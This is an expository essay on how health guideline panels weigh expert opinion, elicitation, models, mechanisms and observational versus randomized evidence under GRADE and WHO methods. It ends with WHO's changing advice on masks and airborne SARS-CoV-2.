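In *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman argue that expert opinion does not belong in the evidence hierarchy, even at the bottom, because it is an interpretation of evidence. They define evidence as facts, actual or asserted, that someone uses to support a conclusion. For example, a surgeon's report of operating on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is evidence. If the surgeon concludes that the operation works, that is an opinion, and the rest of the panel cannot judge it without knowing what it is based on.

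A panel that follows this approach asks experts for the observations behind their opinions. Schünemann and colleagues call these observations expert evidence. The panel rates their certainty much as it would rate a series of case reports, and doesn't rate the opinions themselves. The rating will normally be low, because experts remember some patients better than others and some have a financial or reputational stake in a treatment.

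Guideline developers surveyed specialists on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare disorder in which clots block vessels in several organs within days. They used a standard form to ask how many patients with the disorder the specialists had seen and how large an effect they thought various treatments had. The developers combined the answers, presented them to the panel in the summary of findings, and rated the certainty of this expert evidence as very low because of risk of bias and imprecision. They used the survey anyway because the panel had to recommend something, and individual doctors were already choosing treatments based on experience with far fewer patients.

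The second question on that form, however, asks for an opinion as Schünemann and colleagues define it. A specialist who has treated 12 patients can count the survivors, but to estimate a drug's effect they must also imagine how many would have survived without it. Limiting the form to counts would separate evidence from opinion, but it would leave the comparison to panel members who may never have seen the disease.

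The distinction works better for plain facts. A WHO panel on cervical pre-cancer was deciding whether nurses, midwives or doctors should perform cryotherapy, which destroys abnormal tissue by freezing it. The panel had evidence that nurses got better results than doctors. During the meeting, it learned that junior doctors in some countries earned less than nurses, so a strong recommendation for nurses might have left some poor areas with less treatment. The panel asked its members what they knew about salaries, so that everyone had the same information and the guideline could report it. Schünemann and colleagues would have preferred to collect the figures beforehand, since they normally want no new evidence after the panel's documents are final.

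Much of what guidelines label "expert opinion" has research behind it. In *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*, Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues examined 69 guidelines with 2,390 recommendations, 907 of them labeled expert opinion. For 91% of those 907, the developers gave no reason for using the label. The most common support was research on some other question, including randomized trials (40%) and observational studies (38%). GRADE can already rate such evidence as indirect, but the label hides that evidence. In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) similarly object to the label "consensus-based" because every panel needs consensus to interpret its evidence, so the label does not tell readers how much evidence there was.

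### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Some expertise is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully explain it. A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance but struggle to say how. Schünemann and colleagues describe a guideline on traditional Chinese medicine for skin problems where their distinction is hard to apply. The experts drew on traditional theory, research and their own experience, discussed the questions, and voted on pre-written recommendations. The group had reviewed the research systematically, but the published guideline does not link particular recommendations to the evidence the experts considered. Schünemann and colleagues conclude that readers cannot tell how trustworthy the votes were.

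A structured form would have solved part of this problem, because each practitioner could have reported how many patients with eczema they had treated and how many had improved. But a form cannot record how a practitioner chose the remedy for each patient, and if success depends on that choice, other doctors may not be able to repeat the results. In a letter in reply, *What is opinion and what is evidence?*, the retired paediatrician Forsyth (2019) raised the view that the best clinicians have reliable judgment as well as knowledge.

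A panel can, however, test an expert's reliability even when the expert cannot explain the judgment. Someone who can tell which patients will recover should be able to predict it, and an outsider can count the correct predictions. The panel can therefore assess an opinion either by examining the observations behind it, as Schünemann and colleagues propose, or by checking how often the same person's judgments have proved right.

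### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Formal elicitation collects experts' judgments as numbers under fixed rules. Experts usually answer separately and give a range as well as a best estimate, and an analyst combines the answers by a method chosen in advance. The simplest method gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not.

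For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. In the expert's judgment, the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. These figures divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges uncertainty well, out of every 20 true values, about 1 will fall in the lowest band, 9 in each of the two middle bands and 1 in the highest.

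The analyst then calculates a calibration score and an information score for each expert. The calibration score is the probability that someone who judged uncertainty perfectly would, by chance, miss the ideal pattern by at least as much as the expert did. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

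Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions and then estimate the probability that a new drug reduces deaths. The cut-off for calibration is 0.05. All the figures are invented.

| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Information | Weight | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.974 | 1.0 | 71% | 40% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0% | 95% |
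| C | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.266 | 1.5 | 29% | 60% |

Expert B gave the narrowest ranges, but 8 of the 20 true values fell outside them, when only about 2 should have. In an ordinary meeting, B's confidence might well have persuaded the others. With equal weights, the combined probability is (40 + 95 + 60) ÷ 3, or 65%. With Cooke's weights, it is 0.71 × 40 + 0.29 × 60, or about 46%.

Researchers can seldom check the method on the questions of interest, because nobody knows the answers. Colson and Cooke (2017) used seed questions, whose answers are known, setting the weights with some and testing them on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration and information, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. They did so by producing narrower ranges, although the equally weighted answers were better calibrated. The result is also weak evidence of how well the weights work when the seed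 questions differ from the real one. An expert who knows last year's death rates may be no good at predicting the effect of a new drug, and forecasts about AI face the same problem.

WHO has used Cooke's method to estimate what share of certain diseases people catch from food and what share from water, animals or other people. Such an estimate is easier to check than a show of hands. But a panel would still have to appraise it like other expert evidence, and weighting the experts' answers cannot supply observations that none of them has made.

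### How GRADE rates a model

A mathematical model combines several pieces of information to predict something that nobody has measured directly. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues count even multiplying a baseline risk by a relative risk as a simple model. The most complex include epidemic models with dozens of equations. The paper's approach, which grew out of a 2017 workshop in Canada, does not cover the statistical models that researchers use to analyse data they have already collected.

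Reviewers begin by describing the ideal model for the question, including the population, the options, the outcomes and how these relate. They do this before looking at what exists, so that they don't fit the question to the available data. They can then build a new model, adapt an existing one or compare the results of several. Building one is usually best in principle, but it takes time, money and a good understanding of the problem.

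The same GRADE domains apply to a model's results as to a set of trials, but risk of bias covers both the certainty of the inputs and the credibility of the model itself. Reviewers rate each important input with GRADE, ideally after a systematic review. They also run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see which ones change the result. As with critical outcomes, the overall certainty of the inputs can be no higher than the lowest rating among those that matter to the result.

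A screening model might have high-certainty data on test accuracy, low-certainty data on how fast the disease develops and very low-certainty data on nurses' pay. If no plausible level of pay changes which option looks best, reviewers can disregard the pay data. If the disease's rate of development does change which option looks best, they can rate the inputs as a whole no higher than low.

A model's credibility depends on its structure and assumptions, and on whether it has passed calibration and validation. Modellers calibrate a model by adjusting it until it reproduces known data (Cooke uses the word differently), and validate it by comparing its predictions with data they did not use to build it. Reviewers also assess indirectness in both the inputs, which may come from the wrong population, and the output, which may answer a slightly different question. Unexplained disagreement between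 models may lower certainty further. Agreement is reassuring only if the models are really different, and reviewers must not count one model as two when two teams have run it with different data.

Brozek and colleagues describe this as a general outline. They had no comprehensive tool for judging credibility in each field and no worked-out method for combining judgments of bias across several models. As a result, the test of a model's structure still depends heavily on who applies it, although the test of its inputs is fairly definite.

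### A WHO recommendation that relied on a model

Modelling is a natural way to study how often women should have cervical screening, because the cancer develops so slowly that a trial of different intervals would take many years. For its 2021 guideline, WHO searched for studies that compared intervals using the seven screening approaches it was considering, and found none. It then used a model of 78 low- and middle-income countries that simulates vaccination, screening, treatment and the spread of human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. According to the guideline's methods chapter, WHO assumed that 70% of women would attend each routine screening and 90% would comply with follow-up.

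WHO's *Web Annex B* (2021) gives the ratings. For women in general, most of the model's inputs, such as the accuracy of HPV tests, had moderate or high certainty. WHO still rated the model's results as low certainty because it had doubts about the model's credibility, including its assumptions about attendance and follow-up. The panel therefore made its advice on screening intervals conditional. The team used a related model, based on Tanzanian data, to simulate screening for women living with HIV, and the panel suggested that these women have an HPV test every three to five years.

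The doubts were reasonable. A review of Indian screening programmes, summarised in the same WHO document, found that 10% to 70% of women who needed a colposcopy (a closer examination of the cervix) dropped out, but hardly any did when the clinic offered it on the same day. A model that assumes 90% compliance may describe a well-run programme much better than an ordinary one. Arguably, though, a follow-up rate is an input with its own certainty rating and has little to do with the model's structure. Treating it as an input would probably have given the same result, but two teams could disagree about where to record the problem, or could lower the rating for it twice.

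The same guideline had stronger evidence for its choice of test. A pooled analysis of four randomized trials found a 40% lower risk of cervical cancer with HPV-based screening than with cytology, in which a laboratory examines cells under a microscope. The panel rated the overall evidence as moderate and strongly recommended HPV testing. For this recommendation, the model only supported the findings of the trials and other studies.

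In May 2026 WHO again had to rely on a model, to advise on tests that identify the type of HPV. In data on about 72,000 women with HPV (WHO, 2026), about 18% of those with the most dangerous type already had severe pre-cancer or cancer, compared with about 1% of those with the least dangerous group of cancer-causing types. But no study had screened women by type, treated them accordingly and followed them to see who developed cancer. The modellers ran their simulation with follow-up rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the panel wrote separate recommendations for programmes above and below 60%.

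Programmes with better follow-up should preferably treat women with the more dangerous types immediately and give the others a second test. Where follow-up is worse, WHO suggests treating every woman who tests positive, or at least those with the eight most dangerous types, because many would never return for a second test. Tying the advice to follow-up is sensible because follow-up varies between countries and a ministry can use its own figure. All the recommendations were still conditional, with low certainty. WHO wrote that relying on a model alone "represents low-certainty evidence". If it meant this as a general rule, the rule is stricter than the approach of Brozek and colleagues, which would allow a higher rating for a credible model with strong inputs.

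### How often panels rate their models

Such explicit ratings used to be rare. In *Contribution and quality of mathematical modeling evidence in World Health Organization guidelines*, Lo, Andrejko and colleagues (2022) examined 154 guidelines that the Guidelines Review Committee approved between December 2007 and April 2019. Models informed 101 of the 1,619 recommendations, mostly on infectious diseases, and four of these relied on models alone. Panels had assessed the modelling in a GRADE evidence profile for only 12 of the 101.

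The models were often poorly checked. Of the 68 that Lo and colleagues examined closely, about a third had been calibrated and 29% had been validated. For about a fifth, the modellers reported that changing the inputs or assumptions changed the conclusion. Recommendations that used models were also more likely to have very low certainty evidence than others in the same guidelines (42% against 24%). Panels tend to use models where studies are scarce, so this difference doesn't show that the models caused the low certainty.

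In *Developing WHO guidelines*, Egger, Johnson and colleagues (2018) called for WHO to include modelling studies formally, but reviewers still do not agree on how to rate them. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a European review, started from the lowest certainty among a model's main inputs and then considered the model's credibility and relevance. *Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a review by British infection specialists, gave models no overall rating, on the grounds that no validated method existed, but marked them all down for indirectness. In *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe*, the reviewers devised their own scale. Different teams could therefore rate the same model quite differently, so readers need to see the reasons as well as the rating.

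### When a mechanism counts as evidence

A mechanism is the chain of processes through which a cause produces its effect. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both evidence that the cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism that could explain the correlation. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to confounding, as with coffee and pancreatic cancer. A mechanism may be real but too weak to help patients, or another process may cancel it out.

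One objection to the Russo-Williamson thesis is that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know how. They had prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers explained its main action in 1971. Defenders reply that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. But a large, well-run randomized trial arguably provides that evidence too, because it leaves few other explanations for a difference between the groups. If so, the thesis matters mainly where trials are weak or missing.

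The philosopher Jeremy Howick, writing with two physicians in 2010, set conditions for trusting an argument from mechanism. The causal chain from the treatment to an outcome patients care about must have no important gaps. The argument must also allow for the body's complexity, since a drug can act through several mechanisms at once and any of them may work only some of the time.

The drugs for irregular heartbeat that experts once recommended after heart attacks fail both conditions. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and many doctors inferred from this that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. In the results reported by 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared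 with 26 of 743 on placebo. Nobody had established that suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths, and the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms.

Oral rehydration for cholera is a case where reasoning from a mechanism led to an effective treatment. Cholera kills through the rapid loss of water and salt, and the gut absorbs salty water poorly on its own. In the 1960s physiologists found that the gut absorbs salt and water much better with glucose, and that this process survives in cholera patients. Doctors already knew from intravenous treatment that replacing the lost fluid saves lives, so the reasoning from absorption to survival had no large gap. Early clinical studies confirmed that a drink of water, salts and glucose greatly reduced the need for intravenous fluid. During an outbreak among refugees in India in 1971, doctors who relied mainly on the drink reported that under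 4% of patients died, compared with about 30% before. That comparison had no control group, but it agreed with the physiology and the earlier studies.

GRADE has no separate rating for mechanisms, but its developers say raters consider them under indirectness, when they use biological knowledge to judge whether results from one drug, population or outcome apply to another. When WHO recommended oseltamivir for avian influenza, for example, the argument from seasonal influenza depended on the two viruses being similar enough for the drug to work on both. A mechanism expressed in equations becomes a model, so Brozek and colleagues' test applies to it. Mechanisms matter more in disputes over masks, which involve the physics of aerosols, and over chemicals, where much of the evidence comes from animal and laboratory studies.

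GRADE's caution about surrogate outcomes would have been a useful warning about the heart drugs. But raters who lowered the certainty by only one level for indirectness could still have reported moderate certainty of benefit from drugs that turned out to be harmful. By applying Howick's conditions, they would have found the missing link between the surrogate outcome and the expected benefit.

Under GRADE, raters can also treat a good mechanism as a reason not to lower the certainty of indirect evidence, but not as a reason to raise it. This is a sensible precaution, because researchers can find a plausible mechanism for almost any result once they know it. GRADE is less satisfactory for treatments that contradict well-established science, because it gives raters no explicit way to count the lack of a credible mechanism against them. For example, suppose a few small trials favored a homeopathic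 remedy so diluted that none of the original substance remains. That evidence would start at high certainty, though raters could lower it for bias or imprecision.

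## The objection that randomized trials are given too much weight

Under GRADE's usual rule, a handful of small homeopathy trials would start at high certainty, while decades of data on cigarette taxes would start at low. WHO made the method compulsory in 2009, and public health specialists were soon objecting in print. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can randomize many public health measures, so the evidence on them is observational.
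2. GRADE users start observational evidence at low certainty, and little of it rises.
3. Governments hesitate to act on evidence with a low rating.
4. Grading therefore tilts advice toward drugs, which researchers can test in trials, and toward doing nothing.

People who had used GRADE were less hostile than this suggests. *Current experience with applying the GRADE approach to public health interventions* (Rehfuess and Akl, 2013) reports detailed accounts from 15 groups, most of them at WHO. Twelve reported difficulties, and about half of those called them major. But all the groups that had used GRADE valued the systematic process, and most thought the final ratings were appropriate. The sample may lean toward supporters, since Rehfuess and Akl belong to the GRADE working group and found many participants through its members. They also heard from two organisations that had decided against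 GRADE: the public health centre of NICE, Britain's guideline agency, and the US Community Guide.

### What researchers can and cannot randomize

Rehfuess and Akl give tobacco pricing as an example of a measure that researchers cannot feasibly randomize. A national tax applies to everyone at once, and governments would not set the rate at random. Researchers instead compare cigarette sales before and after price changes, or between countries. In 2011 WHO's cancer research agency reviewed such studies and concluded that a 10% price rise cuts consumption in rich countries by about 4%. The main worry is that governments may raise taxes when smoking is already becoming less popular, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

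Insecticide-treated bed nets are also a public health measure, but researchers have randomized them many times. A treated net kills mosquitoes and so protects the neighbours too, which would reduce the difference between people with and without nets in the same village. Researchers therefore randomized whole villages. A 2018 Cochrane review found that child mortality was 17% lower with treated nets than with no nets, and the reviewers rated this evidence as high certainty.

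Researchers have tested even some tobacco control programs in randomized trials. In the COMMIT trial, which began in the late 1980s, they randomly assigned one community in each of 11 North American pairs to a four-year campaign against smoking. The campaign did not help heavy smokers quit, but it had a modest effect on lighter smokers. A government that cannot reach everyone at once can also choose at random who receives a program first, as Mexico did with cash payments to poor families in the 1990s.

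The objection is therefore right that national taxes and laws can't be randomized, but this isn't true of public health measures in general. Some that look impossible to randomize can be tested by randomizing groups instead of individuals, or by randomizing when each group starts.

### Why observational evidence starts at low

Guyatt and colleagues defend starting observational studies at a low certainty rating because confounding can survive statistical adjustment. The standard example is hormone therapy after menopause. In observational studies, women who took hormones had roughly 40% less heart disease than those who did not. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with more than 16,000 women, reported 29% more coronary events among women taking combined hormones than among those taking placebo.

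The critics' best answer is that observational designs vary greatly in strength. In an interrupted time series, for example, researchers measure an outcome many times before and after a change. Suppose a region's hospitals admit 500 people a month with asthma attacks, and the number has been falling by 2 a month for years. The region then bans smoking in public places. A year later, the old trend would have reduced admissions to 476 a month, but the hospitals have only 430. The researchers attribute the difference of 46 to the ban, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole drop of 70 to it.

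The study compares the same population before and after the ban, so stable differences between smokers and non-smokers matter much less than in a cohort study, which compares exposed and unexposed people. Something else could still have changed at the same time, such as the arrival of a better inhaler, but comparison with a second region without a ban helps to rule that out. Yet under GRADE's standard rule, this study would start at the same level as a poorly adjusted cohort study.

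Studies of smoking bans still show why observational evidence needs care. When Helena, Montana, banned smoking in public places for six months in 2002, its hospital treated 24 heart attacks, compared with an average of 40 in the same months of other years. In 2011 Shetty and colleagues analyzed data from across the United States and found no clear short-term fall in heart attacks after such bans, with large increases about as common as large decreases. Small numbers and selective publication could account for results like Helena's, and reviewers using GRADE can already rate evidence down for either problem. The episode supports those rules more than it supports starting every observational design at low certainty.

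Randy Elder of the Community Guide made a further objection to Rehfuess and Akl. He argued that if many studies have different weaknesses, their errors should push in different directions, so agreement between them should strengthen the evidence. Several other respondents also wanted consistency to be a reason to rate evidence up. This is reasonable when the studies do have different weaknesses. But the hormone studies also agreed with one another, probably in part because the women who chose hormones tended to be healthier in one study after another.

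The working group has accepted part of the criticism. In *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines*, Hilton Boon, Thomson and colleagues (2021) write that the group had looked since it began for a way to rate interrupted time series higher, but had never received or found a clear proposal. They planned to write criteria for rating some of these studies as moderate.

### How closely trials and observational studies agree

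Observational studies and randomized trials of the same treatment give similar results on average, which suggests that observational studies are not usually far off. In a 2014 Cochrane review, Anglemyer and colleagues pooled 14 reviews that had compared healthcare outcomes in the two kinds of study. They divided the odds ratio from one kind by the odds ratio from the other, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average was 1.08 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22), and 11 of the 14 reviews found no significant difference. Toews and colleagues updated the review in 2024 with data from 34 reviews and again found an average of 1.08 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15).

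Critics of GRADE can fairly say that such a small average difference is a poor reason to start observational studies two levels below randomized trials. But an average can hide large errors. If observational studies doubled the true odds ratio for one treatment and halved it for another, the ratios of observed to true values would be 2 and 0.5, which average to exactly 1 on the logarithmic scale that researchers use. A panel makes recommendations about one treatment at a time, so it needs to know how far apart the results of the two kinds of study usually are, and in which direction.

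Agreement between an observational study and a randomized trial depends partly on whether they ask the same question. In 2008 Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the main observational studies of hormone therapy as if it had been a trial, following women from the point when they started treatment. Differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain why the study had disagreed with the Women's Health Initiative trial. In 2023 Wang and colleagues used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. The correlation between their results and those of the trials was 0.82 overall and 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely.

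These comparisons are possible only where trials exist, and most of them concern clinical treatments. They are good evidence that careful observational research on drugs can produce results close to those of a trial, but much weaker evidence about research on a cigarette tax, where there is no trial to check against.

### ROBINS-I and the dispute over the starting level

Hernán's approach also underlies ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions), a tool published in 2016. Reviewers first describe the target trial, the randomized trial that would answer their question if someone could run it. They list the important confounders and then answer set questions about seven possible sources of bias:

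- confounding
- the selection of participants
- the classification of who received the intervention
- departures from the intended intervention
- missing data
- the measurement of the outcome
- the selection of results to report

Reviewers rate a study's overall risk of bias as low, moderate, serious or critical. The overall rating is normally no better than the study's worst rating in any of the seven domains of bias. "Low" means that the study is comparable to a well-run randomized trial.

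ROBINS-I already covers confounding, so a rater who also started the evidence at low certainty would mark it down twice for confounding. The working group therefore changed the rule. In the 18th part of its *GRADE Guidelines*, it explains how to start a rating with ROBINS-I and argues that the tool puts trials and observational studies on a common scale. WHO adopted the change in chapter 18 of its handbook, on complex interventions. Under that chapter, panels may start any body of evidence at high certainty if reviewers have used a rigorous tool such as ROBINS-I. Otherwise, they follow the standard rule.

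For a cigarette tax, the target trial would randomly assign countries to raise the tax or leave it unchanged. The confounders would include advertising bans, incomes, smuggling and public attitudes to smoking. If the real studies had handled these badly, raters would probably lower the certainty rating two levels for risk of bias, from high to low, which is where the rating would have started under the old rule.

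Few studies are likely to keep a high rating. Nobody seems to have counted the final GRADE ratings, but the ROBINS-I scores are a rough indication. In 93 systematic reviews from early 2020 that used the tool's standard scale, an average of 10% of studies had a low risk of bias, 36% moderate, 39% serious and 15% critical. In the five reviews with the best methods, an average of only 2% had a low risk.

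Core GRADE still starts observational studies at low certainty. Guyatt and colleagues say that starting them at high and using ROBINS-I should lead to the same final rating, but they consider the tool slow and hard to use. In *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*, Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues (2025) checked 492 reviews and found only one that met all their criteria for using and reporting it. Five reviews specified a target trial, and about a fifth listed the important confounders. Under *Assessing certainty of evidence*, the guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), non-randomized trials start at high but observational studies start at low.

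The two routes could end at different levels for the best natural experiments, in which researchers study a change that they did not control. Under the new rule, a good interrupted time series with a moderate risk of bias might lose one level from high and finish at moderate. Under the old rule, it would stay at low unless raters found a reason to move it up, such as a large effect. Public health specialists have the most to gain from the new rule in these cases, but a careless team could also use it to rate weak studies too highly.

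### From the trial to the population

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright made a different criticism in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). They pointed out that randomization balances the groups on average over many imagined repetitions, but the groups in any single trial may be unbalanced. An unbiased method can therefore give an answer far from the truth, especially in a small trial. GRADE users can account for much of this by rating down the evidence for imprecision.

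Their larger point is that a trial measures an average effect among the people who took part. To expect the same effect elsewhere, one has to know what helped the intervention work and whether the new place has it too. A trial in Tennessee, for example, found that children learned more in smaller classes. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers, and the gains were disappointing.

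GRADE users would treat this as indirectness. But to decide whether a difference matters, they need to understand how the intervention works, and the trial may not show that. One of Rehfuess and Akl's respondents asked whether a single large trial in one setting could be enough for an intervention that depends heavily on context. Such a trial can keep a high rating partly because there is no second trial whose results could conflict with its own. Observational studies are also hard to apply to other settings, and they are subject to confounding as well. Their advantage is that some cover the whole population that a law affects.

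WHO's chapter on complexity deals with this by having panels ask a broader question. For a levy on sugary drinks, a panel would ask about effects across the whole system, including whether manufacturers change their recipes to avoid the levy. A trial that raised prices in a few shops would miss that effect, because no company would reformulate a drink just for them. WHO advises panels to diagram such effects before choosing their questions, and to consider qualitative research and models as well as trials.

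The chapter also makes some ratings easier to defend. Panels should not rate down for lack of blinding when it is unlikely to affect the outcome, as with deaths. They can consider rating up if better implementation is associated with larger effects, or if a programme worked despite poor implementation. They may also set the threshold at zero.

A threshold of zero can make sense for a whole population. Preventing one death per 10,000 people a year would hardly influence a patient's choice, but it would save 5,000 lives a year in a country of 50 million. However, a small bias can also produce a small apparent effect, however large the study. Low certainty may therefore be the right rating for the small, widespread benefits that public health specialists care about.

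### How readers take "low certainty"

In GRADE, a measure with low certainty of benefit may still work. Several of Rehfuess and Akl's respondents feared that policymakers would miss this and use "low quality evidence" as an excuse to do nothing.

Schneider and colleagues tested how the public reads such labels in two randomized online experiments, published in 2021. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Compared with people who saw no quality label, those who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection was less effective. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation for perceived effectiveness. In one experiment, people who saw a low-quality label were also less willing to use eye protection than people who saw a high-quality one.

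Readers thus seem to think less of an intervention when they see a low rating, without concluding that it is useless. That is partly sensible, because effects found in weak studies often shrink. The experiments give the third step of the objection some support, although they used the older word "quality", and members of the public may react differently from health ministry staff.

Governments do sometimes act on weak evidence. Hilton Boon and colleagues describe a Cochrane review of unconditional cash payments after disasters. The reviewers found no high-quality evidence, and all the studies they found were about droughts, which build up slowly and give more warning than most disasters. At a humanitarian summit in 2016, the United Nations nevertheless called for cash to become the default form of help.

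### Drugs, public measures and doing nothing

A panel can recommend action even when the evidence is rated low. The comparator is usually doing nothing, so a panel that is unsure whether a tax helps must be equally unsure whether doing nothing works just as well. WHO's 2003 tobacco treaty recognises taxes as an effective way to reduce smoking, although nobody had tested one in a randomized trial. WHO had not yet adopted GRADE, but its panels have since made many discordant recommendations, which are strong recommendations based on evidence rated low.

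The objection that grading favours drugs is harder to dismiss. A ministry with one budget may have to choose between a drug that WHO strongly recommends and a tax, law or programme that it recommends only conditionally. Countries adopt strong recommendations more often. The working group wants panels to state the conditions attached to a conditional recommendation, which would help ministries understand the advice, but the evidence for the two options would still be unequal.

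Much of the emphasis on trials arises before anyone applies GRADE. Researchers produce more and better studies of simple treatments for individuals than of complex measures for populations, partly because the treatments are easier to test. Reviewers may then search only for trials, in which case changing GRADE's starting level would not bring in the studies they missed. Half of the people Ingold and colleagues interviewed about WHO's HIV testing guideline thought that GRADE led to too narrow a focus on trials, and some blamed a search filter that removed other studies.

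In the working group's latest advice, *Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluation guidance 44*, Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues (2026) address that problem more directly. They acknowledge that reviewers of public health measures can seldom rely on trials alone. They tell reviewers to rate the certainty of the trials and the observational studies, check whether the results agree, and see which weaknesses lowered each rating. Observational studies can then complement the trials or replace them. For example, if the trials of a programme were sound but included only a few hundred people in one city, a large observational study with similar results could help show whether the programme works elsewhere.

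## Masks and airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2

In early 2020 WHO had to advise governments on how a new virus, SARS-CoV-2, spreads between people and whether masks help to stop it. Masks are an intervention, so a panel can frame the mask question in PICO form and rate the evidence with GRADE. How the virus spreads is a fact about the virus itself, and the evidence comes mostly from outbreak investigations, laboratory experiments and physics. WHO changed its answers to both questions over the next two years. Many scientists thought the changes came far too late, and some blamed WHO's standards of evidence.

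### WHO's statements from 2020 to 2024

Specialists in infection control traditionally divided the particles people breathe out into droplets, which they expected to fall within a metre or so, and aerosols, which are smaller and can float across a room. The distinction matters because hospitals protect their staff from an "airborne" disease with special ventilation and respirators, which fit more tightly than medical masks and filter finer particles.

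The first version of WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), dated 27 March, named droplets and contact as the routes of transmission. On 28 March WHO posted *FACT CHECK* (2020) on Twitter, telling the public that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and that the droplets were "too heavy to hang in the air". On 29 March WHO reissued the brief, adding the word "primarily" before the two routes. It accepted that the virus might spread through the air during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe.

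On 6 April 2020 WHO wrote that current evidence did not support wide use of masks by healthy people. Two months later, WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) told governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep their distance. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, credited "evolving evidence", according to Medical Xpress' *Wear masks in public, says WHO in new coronavirus advice* (2020). Yet WHO still wrote in June that the practice lacked "high quality or direct scientific evidence". The advice changed mainly because WHO gave more weight to other considerations, including the risk from infected people without symptoms, public preferences and the difficulty of distancing.

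On 6 July Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist, and Donald Milton, a specialist in environmental health, published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, an appeal with 239 signatories. They asked health bodies to recognise airborne spread and recommended better ventilation, air filters and less crowding. WHO's *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) followed three days later. WHO now accepted that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but thought droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain the known outbreaks.

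WHO changed its online advice on 30 April 2021 to say that people can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, and on 23 December it added the word "airborne". WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) proposed a single term, "infectious respiratory particles", for particles of every size. It defined transmission "through the air" to cover both inhaling these particles and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth. WHO acknowledged that differences in how disciplines used "airborne" may have contributed to misleading information during the pandemic.

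### How the virus travels

On 10 March 2020, 61 members of a choir in Washington State rehearsed for two and a half hours. One of them had cold symptoms. Health officials counted 52 confirmed or probable infections among the other 60, and two people died. Miller and colleagues modelled the rehearsal and concluded that inhaled aerosols were the most likely main route, because one singer was unlikely to have sprayed droplets on so many people. But the singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so other routes may have contributed.

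An outbreak at a restaurant in Guangzhou, China, is harder to explain without aerosols. In January 2020, ten people from three families at neighbouring tables became infected, while nobody at the other tables fell ill. The first investigators blamed droplets carried by the air conditioning. Li and colleagues then found no close contact on the restaurant's video that could account for the infections, and released a tracer gas to see how the air had moved. The three tables had shared a pocket of recirculating air, with about 1 litre of fresh air per person per second, a tenth of what WHO later recommended for public buildings.

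Researchers had also shown that the virus could survive for three hours in laboratory aerosols. WHO objected that they had produced the aerosols with a powerful machine that didn't reproduce a human cough. It also pointed out that finding the virus's genetic material in hospital air doesn't prove that the virus there is infectious. Both objections were fair. In March WHO called for sampling in patients' rooms where nobody was performing aerosol-generating procedures. By August a team at the University of Florida had collected infectious virus in such a room, between 2 and 4.8 metres from patients.

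WHO then funded a systematic review by Heneghan and colleagues (2021), who found too few studies that had grown the virus from air samples to reach a firm conclusion about airborne spread. In *Ten scientific reasons in support of airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, Greenhalgh, Jimenez and colleagues (2021) replied that this was the wrong test, since measles and tuberculosis are airborne and nobody had ever grown either from room air. Their evidence included infections between people in adjacent rooms of quarantine hotels who had never met, far more transmission indoors than outdoors, and animals that caught the virus from others in separate cages connected only by an air duct.

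*Ten scientific reasons* is an argument by people who had already taken a side, and it states no method for choosing studies, but its examples have different weaknesses. Investigators may have missed a contact in a hotel corridor, but that would not explain the results from caged animals. Elder, of the US Community Guide, wanted GRADE to give more weight to this kind of agreement between different kinds of evidence.

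In a later systematic review, Duval and colleagues (2022) examined 18 outbreaks outside hospitals and judged that the virus had probably travelled more than two metres through the air in 16 of them. Using GRADE, they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

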